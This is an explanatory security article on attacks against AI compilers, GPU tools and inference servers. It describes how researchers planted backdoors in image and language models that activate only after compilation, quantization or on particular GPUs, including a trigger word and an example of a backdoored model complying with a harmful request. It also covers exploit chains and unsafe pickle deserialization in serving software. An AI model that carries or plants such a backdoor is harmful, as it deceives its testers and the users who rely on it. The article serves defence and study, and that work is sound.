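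In smaller tests, the attack also worked with two more compilers (NVIDIA's TensorRT and one based on MLIR) and on the language models BERT and RoBERTa. On the language models, the trigger was a harmless-looking sentence or code comment, and the attack succeeded 99% of the time.

### What the attacker has to know

The attacker must persuade someone to use their model and later be able to put the trigger into its input. An attacker who can do both could use an ordinary backdoor instead, and many users would never scan for one. The compiler attack is therefore mainly a danger to people who test the models they download.

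In the main version of the attack, the attacker also has to know which compiler the victim will use. This isn't hard to guess, because few compilers are popular and anyone can download them. Some attacks also worked with compilers they weren't designed for. The attack on one model, prepared for ONNX Runtime on a CPU, succeeded every time with every combination of compiler and hardware, but success rates varied widely for other models. An attacker can also limit the backdoor to one combination. One version worked 99.8% of the time with `torch.compile` on a GPU and no better than guessing with the others.

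It is less clear how well the attack would survive small changes in the victim's set-up. Chen and colleagues used only one version of each compiler and one model of GPU. A compiler update that reorders the additions could move values across the threshold. If the victim tests the uncompiled model on a different GPU, rounding differences could hide the backdoor for good or reveal it before compilation.

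### Natural triggers in popular models

Chen and colleagues also looked for triggers in models that nobody had tampered with. They compiled 100 of the most-downloaded image models on Hugging Face, one of which had more than 220 million downloads. For each model, they adjusted images until the two highest-scoring labels were almost tied, then checked whether compilation changed which label scored highest. If it did, they replaced the least important pixels with random values, as long as compilation still changed the label at least 80% of the time. They called the remaining pixels a natural trigger and found such triggers in 31 of the 100 models.

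These triggers are better described as ordinary numerical instability than as backdoors. They are large. In one example, the researchers could replace 25,373 pixels without losing the effect, so if the picture was the usual 224 by 224 pixels, the trigger was the remaining half or so. An attacker also can't choose any label, because the label changes only between two that were almost tied. Someone who can adjust an image this precisely could probably make an ordinary adversarial image, which fools the model whether it is compiled or not.

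Other research also suggests that such changes are rare in normal use. *Robustness of deep learning classification to adversarial input on GPUs* (2025) concludes that the order of additions can't change the label of an input far enough from the boundary between two labels. *When an Evaluation Rule Writes Training Labels* (2026) cites a comparison of 75 platforms in which Schlögl and colleagues found that numerical differences rarely changed a label on natural inputs. Exact numerical agreement is a much stricter standard than an unchanged label. The same 2026 paper reports that regenerating a file of numerical training labels on a newer Intel processor left none of the 4,992 entries exactly the same, because a mathematics library had selected a different routine for that processor.

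Natural triggers could still matter if people investigate a suspicious decision by running the same input through the uncompiled model. They might get the correct label and wrongly conclude that nothing had happened.

### Other triggers: the GPU model and faster settings

The difference that activates a backdoor can also come from the hardware. In *Hardware-Triggered Backdoors*, Möller, Imgrund and colleagues (2026) ran a sum that should equal 1 on two NVIDIA GPUs, and got 0.99999994 on the A100 and 0.99999905 on the H100. They then changed three image models so that one chosen picture, with no added trigger, received different labels on different GPUs. To do this, they moved the boundary between two labels very close to the picture, then made small changes to the weights until the two GPUs gave different labels.

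The attack worked in at least 94% of attempts on average, except between two configurations of the A100 that gave identical results on one model. It is narrower than Chen's because it affects only the chosen pictures. In one model, the success rate was above 50% for up to four pictures and fell sharply with more.

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Trusted Weights, Treacherous Optimizations?*, extended the compiler attack to seven language models with one to eight billion parameters. They edited a layer near the end of each model so that a small numerical difference opened or closed a gate, then retrained the later layers to respond to the gate. The default trigger was the word "TRIGGER" at the end of the prompt. They tried three ways to make a model run faster: TorchInductor, the compiler behind `torch.compile`; CUDA Graphs, which records a series of GPU launches and replays it; and quantization,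 which here stores the weights as 8-bit numbers.

| Method | Attacker's answer before optimisation | Attacker's answer after optimisation |
|---|---|---|
| TorchInductor | 11% | 85% |
| CUDA Graphs | 41% | About 60% |
| 8-bit quantization | 4% | 95% |

These rates are for prompts that contain the trigger. The attack barely depends on CUDA Graphs, since the trigger often worked without it. This makes sense because CUDA Graphs mainly changes how the GPU receives its work, not the arithmetic. Quantization changes the numbers most and gave the strongest result. It is also a known danger by itself. *Quantization-Triggered Backdoors in Language Models* (2026) likewise warns that testing a model only at its original precision misses backdoors that quantization triggers.

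Wang and colleagues also ran the models prepared for TorchInductor on vLLM, a popular program for serving language models. The average success rate fell to 55%, so the attack still worked after some changes in software, but much less reliably.

The tests were easier than real use of a language model because the model only had to choose between two answers. They were also limited to 80 examples per task, and the researchers ran each test once. One unmodified model got 1% of the medical questions right, which suggests that nearly all of them had the same correct answer. If so, the backdoored models' perfect accuracy on clean questions means little.

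Wang and colleagues also present an example in which optimisation makes a model comply with a harmful request it otherwise refuses. The example is unconvincing because the unoptimised model also starts to answer the request after apologising.

### A compiler error in a deployed language model

No published attack appears to have targeted XLA, Google's compiler for its TPU chips and other hardware. Clifford and colleagues think their attack would work on any AI compiler. Wang and colleagues mention XLA but did not test it. However, Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes how XLA accidentally changed the output of a widely used language model.

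In December 2024 Anthropic found that its Claude models on TPUs occasionally dropped the most probable next token. The models calculated probabilities with 16-bit numbers, but the XLA compiler converted some operations to 32 bits for speed. Two parts of the program could then rank different tokens as most probable. This mismatch was the expected effect of a default setting, not a bug in XLA.

Anthropic added a workaround, then removed it in August 2025 after rewriting the code. Removing it exposed a bug in XLA's fast but approximate search for the most probable tokens. The search sometimes returned completely wrong results, but only for certain batch sizes and configurations. The bug could also behave differently when engineers turned on debugging tools.

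Anthropic's usual evaluations missed the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from a single bad token. The company switched to an exact search, which made the system slightly less efficient. The incident shows that a large company's tests can miss compiler-related errors, but not that an attacker could control them.

### What the defences cost

Retraining the model on clean data is the best-tested defence against a crafted model. Its results vary:

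| Attack | Success before retraining | Success after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues, three image models | 100% | 5% to 24% |
| Möller and colleagues, three image models | 94% or more in most cases | 0% to 6% after one training step |
| Wang and colleagues, seven language models with TorchInductor | 60% to 100% | 2% or less |

Chen's backdoor was the hardest to remove by retraining, and its success rate afterwards was still well above the clean models' 1% to 10%. Natural triggers also survived. To retrain a model, the user needs trusted data and GPU time, and then has to compile the retrained model and test it again.

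Changes that don't alter the weights take less work but are less reliable. Wang and colleagues added random noise to the input, which cut the average success rate from 85% to 47% but made almost no difference on one model. Higher numerical precision left the rate at 77%. It also made the backdoor visible before optimisation, when the model gave the correct answer on only 23% of inputs with the trigger, but a tester would still have to try the right trigger. Möller and colleagues found that changing the batch size stopped some of their backdoors and left others almost unaffected.

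A user can also scan the compiled model, which is the version that will run. STRIP needs only a model's inputs and outputs, so it should work on a compiled model. Some other detectors need gradients, which many compiled programs don't provide, although models compiled with `torch.compile` do. Scanning the compiled model would take little more effort than scanning the original and would target the weakness that Chen's attack exploits, but nobody seems to have measured how well it works.

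For especially important decisions, an operator could run both versions on every input and compare the labels. This would reveal Chen's backdoor when someone used it, but would give up much of the speed gained from compilation. *Same Text, Different Prediction* (2026) tests a check that needs less computation, designed for text classifiers whose labels change with ordinary serving conditions. The check recomputes only the predictions where the top label has a narrow lead. On new data, it recomputed 22% of requests and caught all 44 changed labels. It might miss a crafted backdoor, because Chen's retraining rewards the model for giving the attacker's label a wide lead.

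Formal verification could in principle prove that compilation preserves a model's decisions. According to Chen and colleagues, existing tools for AI compilers cover only some transformations and look for logical errors, but rounding differences occur even when the compiler's logic is correct.

None of this stops a malicious compiler. Retraining doesn't help, because the compiler can add the backdoor again the next time it runs. Clifford and colleagues suggest running the model twice, once with slight noise to destroy the trigger, and comparing the answers. This doubles the computation, and an attacker could design a trigger that survives the noise. A digital signature proves who supplied the compiled model but doesn't rule out a malicious compiler. Clifford and colleagues mainly recommend rejecting precompiled models and compilers whose source nobody can check, at least for safety-critical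 uses. Someone would then have to review the compiler's code line by line, and its developers might have to drop support for hardware whose makers supply only closed code.

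## How else can compilers and CUDA tools be attacked?

Attackers can also target a compiler as they would any other program, by giving it a file that triggers a bug or by replacing it with a malicious copy. An AI compiler works out memory layouts from a model's graph, which can contain thousands of operations, each with its own sizes, number formats and settings. Much of the code that does this is in C++, where a mistake can corrupt memory.

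The danger depends on where the compiler runs. A developer who compiles only their own models doesn't have to worry about anyone else's input. But a company that hosts other people's models may compile them all on one server. An attacker who used a malicious model to take over that server could steal other customers' models or change the code the compiler produces for them.

### From a hostile graph to corrupted memory

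TensorFlow, Google's machine-learning framework, has a component called Grappler that rewrites a model's graph to make it faster. In February 2022 the project disclosed CVE-2022-23566, an out-of-bounds write in Grappler. One of its functions wrote to an array at a position that a malicious model could control, without checking that the position was inside the array. Loading such a model let its maker write to other parts of the process's memory. This can cause a crash, and an attacker with enough control over the write may be able to run code.

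A milder flaw in TensorFlow's use of XLA was disclosed the same month (CVE-2022-23595). When TensorFlow set up XLA's cache of compiled programs with default settings, it dereferenced a null pointer, which would normally just crash the process. TensorFlow 2.8.0 fixed both flaws.

### Does a malicious model count as an attack?

TensorFlow's security policy describes models as programs and equates running an untrusted model with running untrusted code. It advises users to run such models in a sandbox. Memory corruption in one of TensorFlow's operations counts as a vulnerability only if an attacker can exploit it through a benign, production-grade model. The project would probably not accept the Grappler flaw as a vulnerability today, because the attacker needs someone to load a malicious model.

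This rule is reasonable because TensorFlow's operations are powerful enough that a hostile graph may not need a memory error to do harm, so fixing one overflow would not make the graph safe to run. However, the rule leaves isolation entirely to whoever runs the models. TensorFlow also excludes flaws caused by missing isolation between tenants, and cases where one model brings down a whole server.

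The policy makes an exception for compilation, which "should be safe" with XLA or JAX (another Google framework) through the recommended entry points, though not through some testing and debugging tools. A service could rely on this to compile strangers' models on its own server and run them elsewhere. But under the policy, anyone who reports memory corruption triggered by a model should also demonstrate it on one of Alphabet's published models. A researcher who found a hostile graph that corrupted XLA's memory during compilation might have trouble meeting that condition, even though the graph would contradict the policy's statement that compilation should be safe.

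XLA, TVM and Triton also use LLVM, a general compiler library, to generate machine code, and LLVM's developers define security issues more narrowly. Docker Scout's *CVE-2026-13574* describes a heap overflow in the LLVM code that handles files in LLVM's own intermediate format. The LLVM project replied that this was outside its documented security scope and not a vulnerability. Someone who supplies only a model can't normally give LLVM a file in this format. They would need a model that made XLA or TVM generate input that triggers the overflow, and nothing in the public entry suggests this is possible.

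PyTorch's *SECURITY.md* also describes models as programs and lists several uses whose risks do not count as vulnerabilities in PyTorch. A low number of official vulnerabilities in any of these projects is therefore weak evidence that its compilers can handle hostile input.

### TVM's remote-execution service

A developer who uses TVM to compile a model for a phone needs to test the compiled model on a real phone. TVM has a remote procedure call (RPC) server for this. The server runs on the phone, receives compiled code from the developer's computer, executes it and returns the result.

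Apache TVM's *Security Guide* warns that the RPC server is designed only for trusted users on a trusted network. Anyone who can reach the server can write arbitrary files to it and run any code on it, and the traffic is unencrypted. The developers intend all of TVM's interfaces for trusted users only.

Researchers have reported these abilities as flaws anyway. Huntr's bug-bounty page *apache / tvm* lists reports of file reading and file deletion through the server in 2024 and of code execution in 2025, all marked "informative" rather than accepted as vulnerabilities. That label is consistent with the guide, since the server is meant to run code, but it doesn't make an exposed server any safer. Operators still have to keep the server off public networks and away from tenants, because no update will make it safe for untrusted users.

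llama.cpp has a similar service, which lets one machine use another's hardware to run a model. Its developers did fix a flaw there. Averlon's *CVE-2026-34159* explains that the service skipped all its bounds checks when one field in a message was zero. An attacker could send a crafted graph, read and write the process's memory, and run code without a password. The flaw scored 9.8, and version b8492 fixed it. In TVM's case an attacker wouldn't need a memory error, because the server already offers code execution as a feature.

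### What fuzzers find in compilers

Researchers have found hundreds of compiler bugs by fuzzing, which for AI compilers usually means generating many small models and checking how the compiler handles them. *Coverage-Guided Tensor Compiler Fuzzing with Joint IR-Pass Mutation* (2022) introduced Tzer, which changes both TVM's intermediate code and the order of the optimisations TVM applies to it. Tzer keeps the combinations that reach new parts of the compiler and changes them again. *NNSmith* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2022) generates varied models and uses a constraint solver to make sure their operations fit together.

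Newer fuzzers address particular weaknesses in this approach. OATest, from *Optimization-Aware Test Generation for Deep Learning Compilers* (2025), targets the compiler's optimisations, where it found 33 of its 42 confirmed bugs. Reprise, from *Pattern-Guided Graph Synthesis for Suppressing Known Defects in DL Compiler Fuzzing* (Feng, Ma and colleagues, 2026), avoids finding the same bug repeatedly.

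| Fuzzer | Compilers | New bugs | Confirmed | Fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tzer | TVM | 49 | 37 | 25 |
| NNSmith | TVM, TensorRT, ONNX Runtime, PyTorch | 72 | 58 | 51 |
| OATest | TVM, ONNX Runtime | 56 | 42 | 24 |
| Reprise | TVM, TorchInductor, ONNX Runtime | 25 | 19 | 7 |

The counts are from the time of each publication, so developers may have fixed more since.

Fuzzers can report the same defect many times. Feng and colleagues used an earlier fuzzer, NeuRI, to test three compilers with 10,000 generated programs each. The 127 crash reports for TVM came from only four defects, and the 276 for ONNX Runtime came from two. Reprise therefore stores a description of each known defect, including the operations, number formats and sizes that trigger it. If a new operation would complete one of these patterns, Reprise replaces it before compiling the program. This cut the crash reports on TVM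 from 254 to 25. The figures come from a single run for each setting, and someone has to write each pattern by hand.

Google's own testing has found more bugs than any of these fuzzers. Cano, Saadat and colleagues (2026) report in *XLA from the Trenches* that this testing led to fixes for more than 142 bugs in XLA's compiler for TPUs, with another 103 findings under review. XLA already had nearly 200,000 test cases, which produce well over a million test runs across the supported hardware, but they missed bugs because the compiler can combine operations, sizes and memory layouts in too many ways to test them all.

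One of Google's methods takes almost no extra work. Its engineers already try many compiler settings on operations from real models to find the fastest, so they now also compare the output under each setting with the output under the default. This can reveal bugs in settings that nobody uses yet but that may become the default later.

Google also uses teams of AI agents that read the compiler's code, write tests for it and draft repairs. Other agents look for mistakes in each repair, and a human maintainer has to approve it. The agents sometimes mistake an invalid test for a bug, so when they find an error deep inside the compiler, they have to show that an ordinary high-level program can trigger it.

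### Crashes, wrong results and exploitable flaws

Most of these bugs may be of no use to an attacker. Of NeuRI's 276 crash reports for ONNX Runtime, 272 had the same harmless cause. The software had no version of one mathematical function for 64-bit numbers, so it stopped with an error message. NeuRI found nine defects across the three compilers, and Feng and colleagues linked only one of them, in TorchInductor, to memory safety.

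When a compiler crashes, it has often stopped deliberately because it detected something it can't handle. Cano and colleagues regard these as the easiest bugs to find and diagnose. On a shared server, a customer could still use one to interrupt other people's work. A crash caused by corrupted memory is more serious because an attacker may be able to use it to run code, as with the stack overflow in NVIDIA's tools described below.

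Other bugs produce a program that runs but does the wrong thing. *Demystifying the Silence of Correctness Bugs in PyTorch Compiler* (2026) cites a report that `torch.compile` ignored an assignment and returned the wrong result. Google's engineers consider such silent errors the hardest to catch, because they look like an unstable training run or a slightly worse model. An attacker could exploit one to make a model behave differently after compilation, but would first have to find an error that changed the model's output in a way that helped them.

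A wrong result from the compiler can also cause a memory error. Cano and colleagues list cases where the compiler miscalculates the edge of a block of data, or tells the TPU to copy data from outside the intended memory. Correct code can then have the same kind of overflow as a badly written GPU program. Some faulty programs also read uninitialised memory, which could expose leftover data.

The fuzzers' totals therefore don't measure how many security flaws a compiler has. To count those, someone would have to show that a hostile model can trigger each bug through the normal interface, and that doing so gives the attacker more than a crash.

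### Opening a GPU program to inspect it

NVIDIA's CUDA Toolkit includes two tools for examining compiled GPU programs. `cuobjdump` lists what a file contains, and `nvdisasm` translates its machine code into readable instructions. Both tools have to interpret the file's structure, so an attacker can target them with a malformed file. A cautious person who uses them to check a suspicious file might therefore be attacked, even though neither tool runs the GPU program.

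Unit 42, the research team at security company Palo Alto Networks, ran a fuzzer on both tools for a month and found six flaws in `cuobjdump` and three in `nvdisasm`. NVIDIA fixed them in February 2025. Their severity scores were low, from 2.8 to 3.3, because NVIDIA expected them to cause little more than a crash or a small data leak.

Cisco's research group, Talos, then found a more serious flaw, CVE-2025-23339. *NVIDIA cuobjdump DWARF debug abbreviations parsing arbitrary code execution vulnerability* (Cisco Talos, 2025) describes how `cuobjdump` read a list of debugging information into a fixed amount of space on the stack until it reached an end marker, without checking whether the space was full. A file with a long enough list could overwrite the function's return address. In Talos's test, data from the file determined where the program jumped next, which is strong evidence that an attacker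 could run code with the rights of whoever opened the file.

NVIDIA's *Security Bulletin* (2025) agrees that this flaw may allow code execution. Yet stack.watch's *NVIDIA Cuda Toolkit* lists its score as 3.3, while Cisco Talos gives 7.8. The lower score makes little sense, because under CVSS 3.1 it fits an attack whose only effect is a limited one, such as a partial loss of service. The two organisations also disagree about the cause and effect of two other flaws. Cisco Talos' *Nvidia and Adobe vulnerabilities* covers all five that the group reported:

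| Flaw | Tool | Cisco Talos's assessment | NVIDIA's assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2025-23339 | cuobjdump | Code execution | Code execution |
| CVE-2025-23308 | nvdisasm | Code execution | Code execution |
| CVE-2025-23338 | nvdisasm | Out-of-bounds write | Out-of-bounds write, denial of service |
| CVE-2025-23340 | nvdisasm | Out-of-bounds write, code execution | Out-of-bounds read, partial denial of service |
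| CVE-2025-23271 | nvdisasm | Heap overflow, code execution | Out-of-bounds read, partial denial of service |

stack.watch gives all five the same score of 3.3. A company that patches only high-scoring flaws would have ignored every one of them.

NVIDIA released the fixes on 23 September 2025, more than six months after Cisco Talos reported the `cuobjdump` flaw. GCVE's *CVE-2025-23339* (2025) lists every CUDA Toolkit version before 13.0 as affected. Fixes can take much longer to reach users who get the toolkit from their Linux distribution. Amazon Linux's *ALAS2023NVIDIA-2026-278* (2026), from May 2026, fixes another `cuobjdump` flaw, an out-of-bounds write that can also lead to code execution and had been public since August 2024.

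The practical risk is limited, because someone has to open the attacker's file and the attacker gains only that person's permissions. The risk is higher for a service that automatically examines GPU programs from strangers. Such a service should run the tools in a sandbox without access to credentials or other customers' files.

The toolkit's 2026 flaws are more varied. In January, NVIDIA disclosed four in its Nsight developer tools, three of them with a score of 7.3. One was a command injection, in which software runs part of its input as an operating system command. It affects a script in Nsight Systems, a performance-measurement tool, but only if someone runs the script by hand. MITRE's *CVE-2025-33228* (2026) lists toolkit versions before 13.1 as affected. According to stack.watch, the toolkit's November bulletin covers a division by zero in nvJPEG, NVIDIA's image library, that could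 cause a denial of service.

### Sharing compiled code

Compiling a large model takes time, so compilers can cache their output and reuse it, and teams sometimes share a cache between machines. Anyone who can write to the cache can replace a compiled program with a malicious one, which the next user's process will load. This attack doesn't require a bug in the compiler. If the cache contains code for the host's processor as well as for the GPU, the malicious program can use all of the victim's permissions on the machine.

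Apache TVM's guide tells users to load saved files only from a trusted source. The file formats can also have flaws. In November 2026 NVIDIA disclosed that a crafted TensorRT engine, a file that stores a compiled model, could make the software request far too much memory. The expected effect is a denial of service.

A cache can also return the wrong program by mistake. TVM identified some compiled functions by a hash, a 64-bit number calculated from the types and sizes of their inputs. If two different sets of inputs had the same hash, TVM would reuse a function compiled for the wrong sizes and silently produce incorrect code. The fix compares the full descriptions of the inputs whenever the hashes match.

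TVM's developers rated this flaw as low severity because an accidental match becomes likely only after about 2³² (4.3 billion) different inputs. The rating is reasonable even though a computer can try that many on purpose, because such a search would find a match between two of the attacker's own inputs. Matching a particular victim's input would take around 2⁶⁴ attempts if the hash behaved randomly, and the attacker would also have to share a cache with the victim.

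The safest arrangement is a separate cache for each tenant. If users need to share one, only a trusted build server should be able to write to it, and each machine should check the server's signature before loading a program from the cache. A checksum stored in the same cache is not enough, because an attacker who can replace the program can replace the checksum too.

### Replacing the package

An attacker can avoid all of these obstacles by getting developers to install a malicious package. In December 2022, someone did this to users of PyTorch's nightly builds, the project's daily test versions. These builds needed `torchtriton`, a package that contained the Triton compiler and that PyTorch distributed from its own server. Nobody had registered that name on PyPI, the main public collection of Python packages, so the attacker registered it and uploaded a malicious version. The installer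 `pip` gave the PyPI copy priority over PyTorch's.

The malicious code ran when a program imported Triton. It collected SSH keys, information about the machine and up to 1,000 files from the user's home directory, and sent them out disguised as internet address lookups. Anyone who installed a nightly build of PyTorch for Linux through `pip` between 25 and 30 December could have received it. The stable releases were not affected. PyTorch removed the dependency, renamed its own package `pytorch-triton` and registered a placeholder under that name on PyPI so nobody else could take it.

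Renaming a package doesn't help if the attacker can publish under the real project's name. In March 2026, attackers uploaded two malicious versions of LiteLLM, 1.82.7 and 1.82.8, to the project's PyPI page. LiteLLM is a Python library that lets applications use many language models through one interface. Their code searched for cloud credentials, SSH keys and other secrets. Version 1.82.8 also installed a file that Python reads whenever it starts, so the malicious code could run even in programs that never used LiteLLM.

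LiteLLM's developers believed the attackers had got in through Trivy, a security scanner that the project ran during its builds and that attackers had compromised earlier. PyPI removed the two versions the same day. The developers replaced their credentials, stopped publishing while they investigated, and rebuilt their release process. Anyone who had installed a malicious version also had to replace every secret on the machine, because removing the package does not recover stolen credentials.

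Users can protect themselves from both kinds of substitution by recording the exact version and cryptographic hash of each package and making the installer reject anything else. This doesn't help if the recorded version is already malicious, so waiting a few days before adopting a new release is also useful, unless the release fixes an urgent flaw.

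## How do model files and network requests lead to code execution in AI frameworks and servers?

An attacker who can't tamper with a package can often get code to run by sending data. Files in some model formats contain instructions that the loading program carries out. Inference servers, the programs that load a model and answer requests over a network, sometimes read messages in the same dangerous formats. Other servers accept commands from anyone who can connect, or have memory errors that a crafted request can exploit.

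### Why a pickle file can run code

Pickle is Python's built-in format for saving objects to a file or sending them over a network. It stores instructions for rebuilding each object, including the name of a function to call and the values to pass to it. Orca Security, a cloud-security company, explains that this can be any function, including one that runs operating-system commands. Python follows the instructions while it reads the data, so any malicious code has already run by the time a program can inspect the finished object.

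The attack doesn't corrupt memory, so it works every time and address randomisation doesn't hinder it. Python's documentation warns against using pickle on untrusted data, so this isn't a bug in Python. CERT/CC, a US centre that coordinates the disclosure of software flaws, advises developers to use a data-only format such as JSON.

PyTorch has long used pickle to save models because pickle can store almost any Python object without extra work by the developer. That was convenient when researchers loaded their own files, but many people now load models that strangers uploaded.

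### Restricted loading and safetensors

PyTorch responded by adding an option called `weights_only` to its loading function, `torch.load`. According to BeyondMachines' *Critical remote code execution flaw reported in PyTorch Framework*, this option should restrict loading to simple types such as dictionaries, lists and tensors (the arrays that hold a model's weights). The loader still reads pickle's instructions, but it refuses any function that isn't on an approved list.

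Ji'an Zhou found that a model file could run code even with this option on. OSV's *CVE-2025-32434* (2025) rates the flaw's severity at 9.3 and lists PyTorch 2.5.1 and earlier as affected. Zhou's advisory, which Docker Scout's *CVE-2025-32434* reproduces, doesn't explain the method but notes that PyTorch's documentation had called the option safe, so the flaw mainly endangered people who had taken the recommended precaution.

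PyTorch 2.6.0, released in January 2025, fixed the flaw and made restricted loading the default. The flaw became public in April, more than two months later.

Safetensors, a format from the model-sharing company Hugging Face, does not use pickle. A safetensors file has a JSON header that lists each tensor's name, number format, shape and position in the file, followed by the raw numbers. The file contains no instructions, so its loader does not have to recognise and refuse dangerous ones, as a restricted pickle loader must. The loader could still have a memory error, but the format's simplicity makes one less likely.

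### Code that comes with the weights

A safetensors file doesn't describe how to run the model, so the loading program has to get the model's structure from somewhere else. Some models on Hugging Face come with Python files for this purpose, and those files can contain any code. Loading software normally runs them only if the user sets the `trust_remote_code` option.

The inference server vLLM sometimes ignored that choice. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-4944* explains that vLLM's code for two types of model, NemotronVL and KimiK25, always turned the option on, even if the operator had explicitly turned it off. The maker of a malicious model could then run code on the server. Rapid7's *CVE-2026-4944* scores the flaw 8.8 and attributes it to an incomplete fix for two earlier flaws. The developers had repaired the general loading code but missed the files for these two types of model.

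Another check in vLLM could be skipped because the developers wrote it as an assertion, a statement programmers use to catch their own mistakes. Python ignores assertions when it runs in optimised mode. NVD's *CVE-2026-41523* (2026) warns that a malicious model could then run code on the server. The flaw is harder to exploit than NVD's description of the attacker as "unauthenticated" suggests, because an operator has to choose the attacker's model and run Python in optimised mode, which is off by default. vLLM version 0.22.0 fixes the flaw.

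### From an error message to control of Triton

NVIDIA's Triton Inference Server, which is unrelated to the Triton compiler, runs models from many frameworks. Each framework has its own backend, the component that executes its models. Wiz's *Breaking NVIDIA Triton* describes a chain of flaws in the Python backend, which several other backends use.

The Python backend consists of a C++ component that handles requests and a separate process that runs the model's code. They exchange data through shared memory, a region that more than one process can open by name. Triton also has a feature that lets a client name a region of shared memory for the server to use for inputs and outputs, which saves copying large tensors. The attack uses this feature on the backend's private region:

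1. The attacker sends a large, crafted request that causes an error. The error message includes the full name of the private region.
2. The attacker asks Triton to register a region with that name. Triton doesn't check whether the region belongs to a client or to Triton itself, so it agrees.
3. The attacker sends inference requests that use the region for input or output. These let the attacker read and change the backend's private data.
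4. The region contains pointers and a queue of messages between the backend's two processes. The attacker can alter a pointer to reach memory outside the region, or forge a message for the backend to process.

The chain requires no login. Wiz wrote that it could "potentially" give an attacker full control, but did not publish the details of the last step. The claim is credible because an attacker who can change a program's pointers can often take over the program.

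TechRadar's *Security flaws in key Nvidia enterprise tool* gives severity scores of 8.1 for CVE-2025-23319, 7.5 for CVE-2025-23320 and 5.9 for CVE-2025-23334. None is critical (9.0 or above), because each score covers one flaw on its own. An operator who rushed to patch only critical flaws would have left the whole chain open. Wiz reported the chain on 15 May 2025, and NVIDIA announced the fix on 4 August. Operators need version 25.07 of both the server and the Python backend.

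### ShadowMQ: one mistake in six projects

A large model often runs as several processes on several machines, which have to exchange messages quickly. Many inference projects use the ZeroMQ messaging library for this. Its Python version has a function that receives a message and immediately unpickles it. If the connection doesn't require a login, anyone who can reach it can run code on the receiving machine with a single message.

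In 2024, Oligo Security found this combination in Meta's Llama Stack, and later in five other projects. It named the pattern ShadowMQ.

| Project | Flaw | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Meta Llama Stack | CVE-2024-50050 | Replaced pickle with JSON, October 2024 |
| vLLM | CVE-2025-30165 | Made a newer engine without the flaw the default, May 2025 |
| NVIDIA TensorRT-LLM | CVE-2025-23254 | Added a check on the sender, May 2025 |
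| Modular Max Server | CVE-2025-60455 | Replaced pickle with msgpack, June 2025 |
| SGLang | No CVE when Oligo published | Incomplete fixes |
| Microsoft Sarathi-Serve | No CVE when Oligo published | No fix when Oligo published |

Msgpack, like JSON, stores data without instructions, so Meta and Modular removed the cause. NVIDIA kept pickle, but TensorRT-LLM now checks each message's HMAC, a checksum that only someone with a secret key can calculate, before unpickling it. Anyone who steals the key can still run code. vLLM's change protects users of the default engine, but anyone who chose to stay on the old one still had to keep its port away from untrusted networks.

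Oligo's evidence shows that copying spread the mistake among vLLM, SGLang and Modular. SGLang's vulnerable file begins with the words "Adapted from vLLM", and Modular borrowed from both vLLM and SGLang. The Hacker News (2025) goes further than this evidence and traces all of these flaws to Meta's code, but developers of the other projects may have picked the same convenient function on their own.

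Oligo also found thousands of ZeroMQ connections open to the internet, some of which clearly belonged to working inference servers. The total doesn't measure how many servers an attacker could have taken over, because many kinds of programs use ZeroMQ and most don't unpickle what they receive.

### SGLang keeps unpickling

SGLang's developers added another instance of this mistake in November 2025, the month Oligo published its findings, in a new message broker for models that generate images and video. Igor Stepansky of Orca Security reported it in February 2026, along with the same mistake in a component that splits a model's work between machines. The two flaws, CVE-2026-3059 and CVE-2026-3060, both score 9.8.

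The broker accepted connections on every network interface of the machine. SGLang had a setting to restrict this, but the broker's code ignored it, so the port was exposed even if an operator had tried to keep it private. Servers that handled only text were not affected, because the vulnerable features are off unless an operator turns them on.

SGLang's maintainers answered neither Orca nor CERT/CC, so CERT/CC wrote a patch. The patch made the broker accept only local connections by default, which would have stopped attacks from other machines. It also switched the broker to msgpack but kept pickle as a fallback for messages that msgpack couldn't read. The fallback would have left the broker open to a local attacker, because msgpack can't read a malicious pickle message and the broker would then have loaded it with pickle. CERT/CC published the flaws on 12 March, and SGLang 0.5.10 later fixed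 them.

Stepansky had counted more than 20 places in SGLang that unpickle data, so more reports were likely. CERT/CC's *SGLang contains two remote code execution and one path traversal vulnerability* (May 2026) describes another connection that unpickles data and was open on all network interfaces by default (CVE-2026-7301). The second flaw involves dill, a library that extends pickle and has the same weakness (CVE-2026-7304). The third let anyone who could connect upload a file to any folder the server could write to (CVE-2026-7302). The maintainers had again not responded, and no fix was available when CERT/CC published.

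A critical flaw from October 2026 had a different cause. In SGLang 0.5.10 to 0.5.22, a data-filtering function ran an attacker's text as Python code, according to OffSeq's *CVE-2026-111391* (2026). Version 0.5.10 was also the one that fixed the broker, so operators who had updated promptly in the spring had to update again.

### The same pattern in LMCache and TensorRT-LLM

LMCache speeds up servers such as vLLM by storing intermediate results for several requests to share. It can run as a separate server that vLLM's processes reach through ZeroMQ. The Hacker News' *Unpatched Critical LMCache Flaw Lets Unauthenticated Attackers Run Code Remotely* (2026) reports that this server unpickles part of a message before checking the message's type. The security company JFrog disclosed the flaw, CVE-2026-105192, on 7 October 2026 with a severity score of 9.8. The latest stable version, 0.5.5, was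 vulnerable, and LMCache had no fix that day.

By default, the LMCache server accepts only local connections, so the flaw is dangerous only if an operator changes that setting. But the project's example for Kubernetes, a system for running containers on many machines, has the server accept connections on every network interface, and LMCache's official container images run it as root. An operator who followed the project's examples could therefore have ended up with the most dangerous configuration.

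Deserialization flaws also recurred in TensorRT-LLM. Eventus Security's *NVIDIA vGPU Vulnerability Triggers Hypervisor Escape*, which is about TensorRT-LLM despite its title, lists two in versions before 1.2.1. CVE-2025-33255 is in a server that coordinates processes, and CVE-2026-24163 is in an environment for testing remote calls. An attacker could exploit either over the network without logging in. NVIDIA's earlier check on ZeroMQ messages evidently didn't cover every place where the software rebuilds objects from a message.

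### Memory errors that a request can reach

The most serious vLLM flaw of early 2026, CVE-2026-22778, affected servers whose models accept video and didn't involve pickle. If a user sent an invalid image, vLLM returned an error message containing a memory address. NVD's *CVE-2026-22778* estimates that this cut the guesses needed to defeat address randomisation from four billion to about eight. The attacker could then send a link to a malicious video, which triggered a heap overflow in the video software that vLLM relies on and let the attacker take over the process.

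As with Triton, an error message leaked the information that made the other flaw exploitable. GitLab's *CVE-2026-22778* (2026) adds that vLLM requires no login by default, and that the attack was feasible even if the operator had set a key. The flaw affects versions from 0.8.3 and has a severity score of 9.8. When it was disclosed in February 2026, Orca Security knew of no confirmed attacks and advised operators to update to 0.14.1 immediately.

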